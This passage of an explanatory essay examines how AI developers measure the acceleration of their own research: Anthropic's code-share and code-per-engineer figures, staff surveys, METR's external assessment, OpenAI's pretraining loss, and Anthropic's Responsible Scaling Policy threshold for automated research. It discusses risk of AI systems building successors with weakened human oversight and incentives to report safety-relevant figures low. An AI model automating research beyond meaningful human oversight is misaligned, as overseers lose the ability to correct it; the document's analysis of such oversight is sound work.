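The 26 percent depends on where Anthropic sets the threshold between collaborating and leading. If 100 equally important tasks all fell just short of level 4, a slightly better model might raise 26 of them to level 4. The share that Claude leads would then rise from 0 to 26 percent, even though the work had barely changed. Something like this may explain part of the rise at Anthropic, where the share was under 1 percent in February according to IT之家, or 1 percent in March according to Reuters. The rise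 doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful in half a year.

The weighting of the categories also matters. If all 378 detailed categories counted equally, Claude would lead about 98 of them, but those 98 could take up half of the staff's time or very little of it.

The judge is also a Claude model, so it could share the blind spots of the model that studied the tasks. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the method, suggests that an outside check would require a common method and a test of the judge by someone independent or by another company's model.

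The rating is a better guide to research automation than the amount of code, because it covers planning and analysis and doesn't rise just because Claude writes longer programs. But it is much harder to reproduce, since two people with access to the same repository could quickly agree on the number of lines but might struggle to agree on who led a project.

### Is this redefinition?

AI developers have redefined their speedup measures. Between January and October 2026, Anthropic switched from counting pull requests to counting lines of code, and from reporting AI-assisted code to reporting AI-authored code. It also added a rating of research work and may have widened what it counts as output per engineer. OpenAI shifted its emphasis from AI's share of code to agent time and task success.

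The changes don't look like an attempt to hide bad news. Twitter's monthly users had been falling when it stopped reporting them, but Anthropic's code share was rising, and there is no evidence that its pull requests were falling. Code share was also close to its maximum, so it made sense to start measuring planning and judgment. The change from assisted to authored code made the figure harder to inflate.

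Anthropic has also disclosed more about some of its measures than many retailers do about same-store sales. It explained why it had two figures for its code share in June, and it published a chart of output per engineer for every quarter since 2021. The weakest points are the switch from pull requests to lines of code, which gave a far bigger number, and the jump from eight times to 45 times, where readers can't tell whether the cause was growth or a change in method.

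Reuters reports that Anthropic will publish the new measures regularly, so outsiders will be able to see whether it keeps the definitions fixed. Even if it does, later figures may not be comparable with the 26 percent, because Anthropic will presumably replace the Claude model that does the grading. A newer model might give a 3 to work that the old one gave a 4. Anthropic could correct for this by having both models grade the same month's work and publishing both results, much as Twitter published its corrected user counts next to the old ones.

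## Do the published figures overstate how much faster AI research is going?

A speedup figure can describe how much code a company produces, how fast its people work or how fast its models improve, and readers easily mistake one for another. At Anthropic, these three figures differ widely.

| Quantity | Figures for Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter, over 45 times in the third |
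| Speed of individual work | About 4 times by staff estimates for Mythos Preview, about 12 times in an October poll |
| Pace of progress | About 2 times the earlier pace, over the year to October |

Some of the gap between the published coding speedups and the overall speedup of AI research comes from inflated figures. But there would be a gap even if every figure were accurate, because coding is only part of research.

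### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, 20 hours of it shrink to 2.5. The week's work now takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast (40 ÷ 22.5). In general, if coding takes a fraction f of research time and becomes s times faster:

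research speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of time spent coding (f) | Coding 8 times faster | Coding 45 times faster | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.91 | 3.75 | 4 |

For someone who codes half the time, raising the coding speedup from 8x to 45x adds very little to how much faster they work overall, because the other half of their work still takes almost as long as before. The share of time spent coding affects the overall gain much more than the published multiple does.

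The formula assumes that AI helps only with coding, which makes the result too low, since Claude also helps plan and analyze experiments. It assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which makes the result too high if AI writes longer or less useful programs. It also assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work as before.

That assumption about the mix can't be right for Anthropic. Its figures measure how much code each engineer produces, not how long a given program takes to write. With a fixed mix, an engineer who finished 1.8 times as many projects would produce 1.8 times as much code, and someone who used to code half the time could never produce more than twice as much. An eightfold rise means people now write more code for each piece of research. Some of that code may be padding, but some may be useful, for instance if a researcher tests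 ten ideas instead of working out which one is best.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold figure implies if researchers can trade coding off against other work. The simplest version of his model uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, where C is code and N is everything else a researcher does:

research output = C^0.5 × N^0.5

Both exponents are 0.5 because Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

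Kwa found that this result barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a fairly poor substitute, coding must have become about 23 times faster to explain the extra code. In that case, researchers now spend only 17 percent of their time on coding, which leaves much more for everything else, and their output is 2.7 times higher. If code is a fairly good substitute, coding is only about 5 times faster, but researchers spend most of their time on it and their output is 2.9 times higher. The method works much less well for the later figure of 45 times, where output is about 3.7 times higher in the first case and 12 times higher in the second.

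Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion, mostly because they questioned the value of the extra code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in code is 4.4 times, and the model's estimate of the speedup falls to 2.1. One colleague also allowed for code of very little value and thought the real increase might be nearer 2.5 times, which would give a speedup of about 1.6. The model also assumes that people divide their time sensibly, but they may be writing more code partly because it has become more fun. Kwa's own best guess for the speedup was about 2.5.

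Even if Kwa is right about individual researchers, the company as a whole would speed up less, because experiments also need computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If staff worked 2.8 times as fast with the same computing power, software progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. So even if the code was counted correctly, an eightfold increase in it is compatible with research going less than twice as fast.

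### Do people know how much faster they are?

Asking staff avoids having to decide what a line of code is worth, but people can misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without, assigned at random. They thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but METR (2026) reports that their tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

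Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown no longer applies. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant, though people who mistook a 19 percent slowdown for a 20 percent speedup might well notice a fourfold gain.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18 percent for the original developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR warned that the true gains were probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

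Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it, plus one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total by about half, from 38 hours to about 18. But if the developer leaves out the long task to avoid the risk of having to do it without AI, the researchers see a cut of only 10 percent, from 18 hours to 16.2. One participant described avoiding this kind of task.

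METR also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. By early 2026, the best experimental method was failing because AI had become too useful for people to give up for half their tasks. Their reluctance is evidence of a real gain, but it doesn't show how large the gain is.

Staff surveys have other faults. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative, which matters in a small sample. METR recommended finer response options. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it fully.

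METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey among the non-public evidence the report relied on, so readers couldn't have examined it themselves.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined Anthropic's pace of progress directly. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, staffing and each stage of training, internal forecasts, and time with about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

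The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included unreleased models, for which METR could use the date when most employees got access.

The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how the index spaces easy and hard tasks, since there is no natural unit of capability. Under other reasonable spacing assumptions, METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

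Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

After considering the unpublished evidence as well as the index, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the previous two.

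The index covers only well-specified tasks, which is an important limit. A computer can grade a program by running tests on it, but a decision about which research direction to pursue is much harder to grade. If models are improving more slowly at work that is hard to grade, the index won't show it.

Some outside readers of METR's chart thought that a one-time jump could explain much of the rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with a jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, and found that this also fit well. A jump with no faster growth afterwards fits the public models, but the unreleased ones rule it out, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Access to internal data therefore changed the answer, even though the number of models is small.

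### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company can also speed up by hiring more people, buying more computing power or discovering a better training method. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher said they were trying many more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to code, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

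Tadepalli argues that the AI share is below 50 percent once we count the computing power used for experiments, as distinct from training finished models. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test their extra ideas. In the model above, doubling both labor and R&D compute doubles the rate of software progress, but doubling labor alone multiplies it by only 1.46, so on this accounting less than half of the increase comes from labor.

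The argument depends on Anthropic having increased its R&D compute that much, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. It also depends partly on what is counted as AI's contribution, since Anthropic might not have bought the extra computers if AI hadn't made its researchers faster.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores on the public index started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credits that to coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores had no such change in 2024 but had a very similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from the same training method a year later.

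This explanation fits METR's view that AI wasn't the main cause at first. It explains less well why progress was still so fast a year later, unless the new method permanently raised the rate of improvement, as it seems to have done at OpenAI. METR had internal evidence on the causes but couldn't publish most of it. The doubling is therefore better established than the 80 percent, which METR called a guess.

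### Can staff be 12 times faster if models improve twice as fast?

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

A poll result of 12 and a measured pace of 2 seem to conflict, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that they may both be right. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from the doubled pace and works backwards:

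1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more out of it. If only the research part speeds up, it has to go perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Research needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor has to speed up by the square of that amount, or 4 to 9 times.
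3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary speedup may have risen to about 10 times.

The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the poll's 12 is weaker support than it seems, because each step is uncertain. Redwood Research had guessed 5 for the same quantity, and an estimate from Anthropic implied about 40, so almost any answer the staff might have given is compatible with a doubled pace.

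The bottleneck formula gives a reason to doubt the poll's figure of 12. For someone to work 12 times as fast overall, AI has to speed up at least 92 percent of the job, because the other 8 percent, done at the old speed, already takes about a twelfth of the original time. If 5 percent of the job got no faster, the rest would have to go more than 28 times as fast. That seems like a lot at a company where, by its own rating, Claude led only 26 percent of research work in August. People may also be counting tasks they wouldn't have done without AI. Still, if the poll overstated the speedup by a factor of two, the real gain would be sixfold, which is very large.

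### What readers can't check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on something it couldn't show. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

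Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since a competitor would learn a lot from knowing which methods had worked. But without the details, an outsider who thinks METR gave AI too much credit can't reject one adjustment and recalculate the total, as an investor can with Tarn's reconciliation.

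METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. An auditor is paid by the client but can insist on seeing the records, whereas METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show. METR noted that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities research, and that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

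None of this suggests that METR was wrong. The reported acceleration is more credible because outsiders examined the data, but nobody else can repeat their analysis.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. This measure depends on neither code counts nor staff opinions. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts. OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

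Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

The sevenfold acceleration and Anthropic's twofold one are measures of different things. The sevenfold figure is based on loss, which doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write useful code. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was a far better model, mostly because of later training. OpenAI's models therefore improved substantially during the period when loss improved slowly.

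*gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the baseline is unusually low, and it would be fairer to compare the recent rate with the average for the whole period. Three and a half years at the old rate and nine months at the new one give an average fall of about 0.046 a year. The recent rate is 3.4 times that, so switching to this baseline would by itself halve the multiple.

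There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the sharp bend might be an artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledged having only a small sample of test data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indexes stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss broke from it. In a December 5 research note, METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

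OpenAI's record is most useful for seeing when pretraining improved. It can't show how much AI contributed or how much faster research is going overall. It did prompt a competitor to publish comparable data. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

### Are the figures inflated?

The code figures are too high as measures of research speed, because Anthropic's code per engineer has grown far more than its pace of progress. Nothing suggests that Anthropic miscounted the code, and Trump Hotels' announcement likewise contained no false number. But Anthropic was more open than Trump Hotels, because it warned readers that the eightfold figure overstated the real gain.

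The timing makes this comparison slightly unfair to the code figures. Anthropic's code per engineer was only about 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, and code written in September can't have helped to build a model that staff were already using in March. Some of the recent increase may show up in later models, but the bottleneck calculation gives little reason to expect a 45-fold rise in code to produce a similar rise in progress.

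The staff estimates are probably too high as well, though it's unclear by how much. Anthropic's estimates of its pace of progress are an exception. Mowshowitz reports that the documents Anthropic published with two recent models put the acceleration at about 1.7 times and at least 1.5 times, both below METR's later figure. METR also thought that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration.

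The figures that are easiest to count are therefore the most inflated, and readers who know this could underestimate the speedup. Someone who dismissed the eightfold figure as hype might conclude that little had changed, even though Anthropic had probably just made two years' progress in one.

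## When would an AI developer prefer a lower figure?

Companies that publish adjusted earnings usually want the number to be high. AI developers have reasons to want a high speedup figure too, but they also have reasons to prefer a lower one, because a large speedup can trigger their own safety commitments, invite regulation or alarm the public. Anthropic's published estimates of its pace of progress were lower than METR's, so the reasons to prefer a lower figure are worth examining.

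Tarn, the recipe app, could end up in the same position. Suppose a new law puts extra duties on apps with more than 12 million monthly users, much as the European Union does for platforms with 45 million. Tarn's count is slightly over 12 million, and it includes people with two accounts twice. The law would give Tarn's managers a good reason to count them once. The new count would be more accurate, but the managers would have adopted it because it was lower.

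Anthropic already faces political pressure. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security, not the pace of research, but the order shows how abruptly a government can intervene. After METR published its assessment in November, Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see what METR had seen.

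### Companies that wanted to look less profitable

Accounting researchers have studied this motive since the 1970s. Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued that high profits expose a company to taxes, price controls, antitrust cases and wage demands. They called these political costs, and predicted that large companies, which attract the most attention, would favor accounting methods that lower their reported profits. They tested this in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (1978), using letters companies wrote about a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation. Among companies whose reported earnings would fall, the larger ones were more likely to support the proposal. This fits the prediction, though large companies differ from small ones in other ways, such as how easily they can afford a new accounting system.

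Jennifer Jones ran a sharper test in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (1991). US companies that are losing business to imports can ask for tariffs or quotas. The International Trade Commission, a federal agency, then investigates whether imports have harmed the industry, and must by law consider the industry's profits. Managers who want protection therefore have a reason to report low profits in the year of the investigation.

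Jones studied 23 companies in five industries, including cars, steel and footwear. She looked at accruals, the gap between earnings and cash flow. Managers have some control over accruals because they have to estimate, for example, how many customers won't pay their bills. Accruals also vary for ordinary reasons, so Jones used each company's earlier years to estimate what was normal for it:

expected accruals = a + b × change in revenue + c × plant and equipment

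She divided every term by the company's assets at the start of the year so that growth wouldn't distort the results. In the year of the investigation, accruals were significantly lower than this equation predicted. The companies had apparently used their discretion to look less profitable, even though auditors had checked their accounts.

The main weakness of the test is that companies asking for protection are often doing badly, and equations like this one can misclassify unusually bad results as manipulation. Still, her design is a good model for studying AI developers, because she knew in advance when managers would want a low number and had an estimate of what it should have been.

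### What is the acceleration threshold?

For Anthropic, the most obvious reason to want a low figure is the acceleration threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds covers automated research, and Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

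- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI. "Extended" means at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, and not from extra staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

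In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, a developer in a normal year uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, so the increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

The wording has changed several times. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the revisions.

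| Version | Date | Acceleration threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two years of average 2018–2024 growth in "effective" computing power (hardware and algorithms combined) in one year |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Makes clear that overall capabilities must improve twice as fast, not that researchers must be twice as productive |
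| 3.4 | July 2026 | Twice both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate without much help from AI |

Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy. The 2025 wording supports this, since it was already about growth in effective computing power. But staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which would have easily crossed the threshold if it were read as applying to researchers' productivity.

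The speedup figure also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer's models used to gain an average of 10 points a year on some index, with one faster stretch at 12, and now gain 20. Progress is 2 times the old average but only 1.7 times the fastest stretch, so switching from an average to the fastest rate makes a threshold harder to reach if everything else stays the same. But the two baselines here also cover different things. The old average covered the whole industry's progress from 2018 to 2024, while the new baseline is progress that Anthropic has observed without much AI help, so nobody can tell from the wording alone which version is stricter.

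In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He worries about a model that technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, because he expects Anthropic or any other leading developer to change the threshold or find some other way around it. He also expects them to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it doesn't technically cross the threshold. He thinks developers should meet a much higher bar before loosening a rule that is about to apply to them.

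### What would crossing it cost?

A developer's incentive to stay below the threshold depends on what it must do after crossing it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, says that under the original policy Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. A developer bound by such a promise could fall months behind its competitors if it reported a high figure.

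Since February 2026 the consequences have been milder. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Its plans at this threshold include doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems, and writing risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It had already launched the security projects by April.

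Crossing the threshold doesn't force Anthropic to stop, and the company was already doing some of the required work. But crossing it would draw attention to the stricter industry recommendations, which call for security that can protect models from malicious employees and well-resourced attackers, including states. If Anthropic fell short of these after declaring that its models had crossed the threshold, it would be easy to criticize. The company therefore has some reason to prefer a figure below 2, but less than it had under the original policy.

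### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low" and judged Claude Opus 4.6 far from able to fully automate such work. That month, Anthropic also acknowledged that ruling out an earlier, lower threshold for automated research required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) came out in mid-August, covered models up to July 15, and included a section on the updated threshold. As Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes, Anthropic now rated the risk "low" instead of "very low". It thought AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. It was less confident of this than before, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

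METR also saw a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In May, METR had recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which show changes early. METR later used one such indicator from the private report to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

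METR objected that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are compatible with 1.97, but a reader who saw "less than two" in the public report could easily have assumed that the true figure was 1.3.

Anthropic's wording is defensible if the question is only whether the threshold had more likely been crossed than not. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure is above 2 is then 46 percent. If the estimate is probably too high, and 1.8 is a better guess, the chance is 25 percent. "Not yet" is the more likely answer in both cases. But a safety evaluator would want to know that the chance was at least one in four, and the public wording did not indicate this.

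The policy also allows for a threshold that Anthropic only expects to reach, and the definition sets no time limit on that expectation. A company whose estimate was just below 2 and rising could reasonably have declared the threshold met in August, or it could have waited for better evidence.

By November Anthropic was emphasizing its expectations. According to Europa Press, it told investors in a November 2 amendment to its S-1 that it might imminently meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. It based this on internal estimates and what it expected of future models, not on current ones. Three days later METR published its assessment, which included its estimate of about twice the earlier pace. Cotra concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. In another amendment on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold,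 again citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

### Was the August figure low on purpose?

A single estimate just below a threshold isn't evidence of a motive, even if it looks suspicious. If the pace of progress rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times the old rate over a year, an honest company would have had to report a figure just below 2 at some point. To test whether companies adjust their earnings to pass a target, researchers check thousands of results to see whether too many fall narrowly on the favorable side, a pattern that one result can't show.

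An estimate can also be low for innocent reasons. Anthropic warned investors that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. If the pace rises steadily over a year from the old rate to 2.5 times that rate, the average for the year is only 1.75 times the old rate. The trailing average understates the current pace, just as a growing company's revenue for the past year is lower than its run rate.

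A general index can also miss progress in research skills. Mowshowitz compares Mythos 5 with an internal system Anthropic called Model 2, which was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't train it in many general skills. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company didn't plan to release it. If a developer's best research models are specialists like this, a general index will understate how fast its models are improving at research.

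Anthropic also doesn't seem to have tried to hide the number. It gave METR the private version and told the public that it had become less confident. It could have redacted the 1.97 and its admission that the speedup might have exceeded 2 from METR's review, but both became public. However, this happened almost three months after the August report, and only because METR had asked for access and Anthropic had agreed.

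The public wording in August was less informative than it could have been. This one report isn't enough to tell whether the cause was caution, a wish to avoid the consequences of the threshold, or just the habit of treating a threshold as a yes-or-no question.

### What Anthropic told investors and safety readers

If Anthropic were adjusting its figures to suit different audiences, we would expect it to report larger speedups to investors than to safety evaluators. At first glance, its 2026 figures fit this pattern.

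| Date | Document | Main readers | Speed of research or engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | *When AI builds itself* | Governments and the public | 8 times as much code per engineer |
| August | Risk report, public version | Safety evaluators and the public | Research faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Risk report, private version | METR | Central estimate just below 2, possibly above |
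| November 2 | Amended S-1 | Investors | Over 45 times as much code per engineer; threshold may be met imminently |
| November 10 | Amended S-1 | Investors | Threshold met, based on expectations |

But code per engineer and the pace of progress are different quantities, so the gap between them isn't evidence that Anthropic told one audience more than the other. The statements about the threshold are a better comparison. Investors got the stronger statements, but three months later, when Anthropic had newer models and more data.

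The warnings also don't read like advertising. In the November 2 filing, Anthropic told investors that using AI to build more capable AI could be a considerable safety risk, and that rapid acceleration could undermine its plans for overseeing and reducing such risks. It said it didn't expect that Claude could safely design and build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight. Investors might take these statements as a sign that the technology is impressive, but also that Anthropic might have to slow down.

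Anthropic also does not always play down acceleration when it addresses governments and the public. In June it published the eightfold figure in a report that the Council on Foreign Relations considered arguably the most important of several recent developments at the company. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building new AI as his first concern and called for the industry to slow down. A steel company seeking tariffs gained nothing from announcing high profits, but a developer arguing for a slowdown is more persuasive if it can show that AI research is accelerating. Political considerations can therefore lead a developer to prefer a higher figure as well as a lower one.

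### How could anyone detect bias in both directions?

Bias is the published figure minus the best independent estimate of the same quantity for the same period. If incentives pushed Anthropic's figures in both directions, the bias would tend to be positive in documents for investors and customers, and negative in reports used to decide whether a safety threshold applies. It would also change when the incentives changed. Jones could look for such changes because she had many years of accounts for each of 23 companies and knew when the investigations took place.

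The record for AI developers is far too thin to support a conclusion. It consists of one company, one threshold, one pair of public and private reports that outsiders have compared, and one independent assessment with deep access. That assessment doesn't match the August report exactly, because METR estimated the pace as of October, while Anthropic was describing models from July or earlier. In the autumn, Anthropic published speedup estimates with two models, about 1.7 times and at least 1.5 times. Both were lower than its private estimate in August, but this doesn't establish understatement, because "at least 1.5" is a minimum and neither figure necessarily measures exactly what the private estimate did.

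The coming year should provide a better test of whether the threshold affected Anthropic's estimates. Anthropic has now declared the threshold met, so it no longer gains much by reporting a figure just below 2. It expects to publish risk reports every three to six months, so the next one should appear by about February 2027. If its estimate then jumps while independent measures of its models show no similar change, it will look as if the threshold had kept the earlier figures low. If the estimate and the independent measures rise together, caution and late data will be the better explanation for the earlier figures.

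## Do securities rules already cover AI speedup figures?

US securities law already applies to AI speedup figures, but mostly by banning developers from misleading investors. No securities rule specifies how a developer should measure AI's contribution to its research. Code share is a good test case because Anthropic has published it on its website and in its S-1, which are subject to different rules.

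### Why Regulation G doesn't apply

Regulation G, the rule that requires reconciliations, covers only non-GAAP financial measures. The definition in the SEC's *Part 244 — Regulation G* leaves out "operating and other financial measures and ratios or statistical measures" if a company calculates them only from GAAP amounts, operating measures or both. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2024) gives unit sales and the number of employees or customers as examples.

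Code share is one count of code divided by another, so the exemption clearly covers it. A ratio loses the exemption only if its numerator or denominator is a non-GAAP figure. Tarn, the recipe app, could publish revenue per user without a reconciliation because revenue is a GAAP amount, but it would need one for adjusted profit per user. An AI developer would also need one if it subtracted share-based pay from its research spending and divided the result by lines of code.

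The exemption makes some sense because a reconciliation has to start from an official figure, and GAAP has no such figure for code. The SEC could have required companies to define these metrics instead, but Regulation G doesn't do so. Winston & Strawn recommends that companies define them anyway.

Regulation G also covers only public companies, as the SEC stated when it adopted the rule, so it didn't apply to Anthropic until November 2026. But being exempt doesn't make a false number legal. Under the SEC's *17 C.F.R. Part 244—Regulation G*, whether a company complies with the regulation doesn't in itself affect its liability for fraud.

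### The 2020 guidance on metrics

Public companies' annual and quarterly reports include a section called management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), in which managers explain the results and what might change them. An S-1 has one too. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management’s Discussion and Analysis* (2020), also known as Release 33-10751, covers metrics in that section, including operating metrics such as active users and same-store sales. According to KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020), the SEC generally expects a company to give:

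- a clear definition of the metric and how the company calculates it
- the reason it is useful to investors
- how managers use it to run the business.

If a company changes how it calculates a figure, the SEC asks it to consider disclosing, where material, what changed, why, and how the change affects current and earlier figures. If the change is big enough, the company may need to recalculate the earlier figures.

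The code figures in Anthropic's S-1 seem to fall short on the first point. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) noted that the company didn't specify what counts as a contribution. An investor therefore can't tell which code the figures cover.

The request to explain changes will matter more from now on, because the S-1 was Anthropic's first public registration statement. Its first annual report should be due by about the end of March 2027. If the MD&A in that report gives a code share calculated by a different method from the S-1's, the guidance would call for an explanation.

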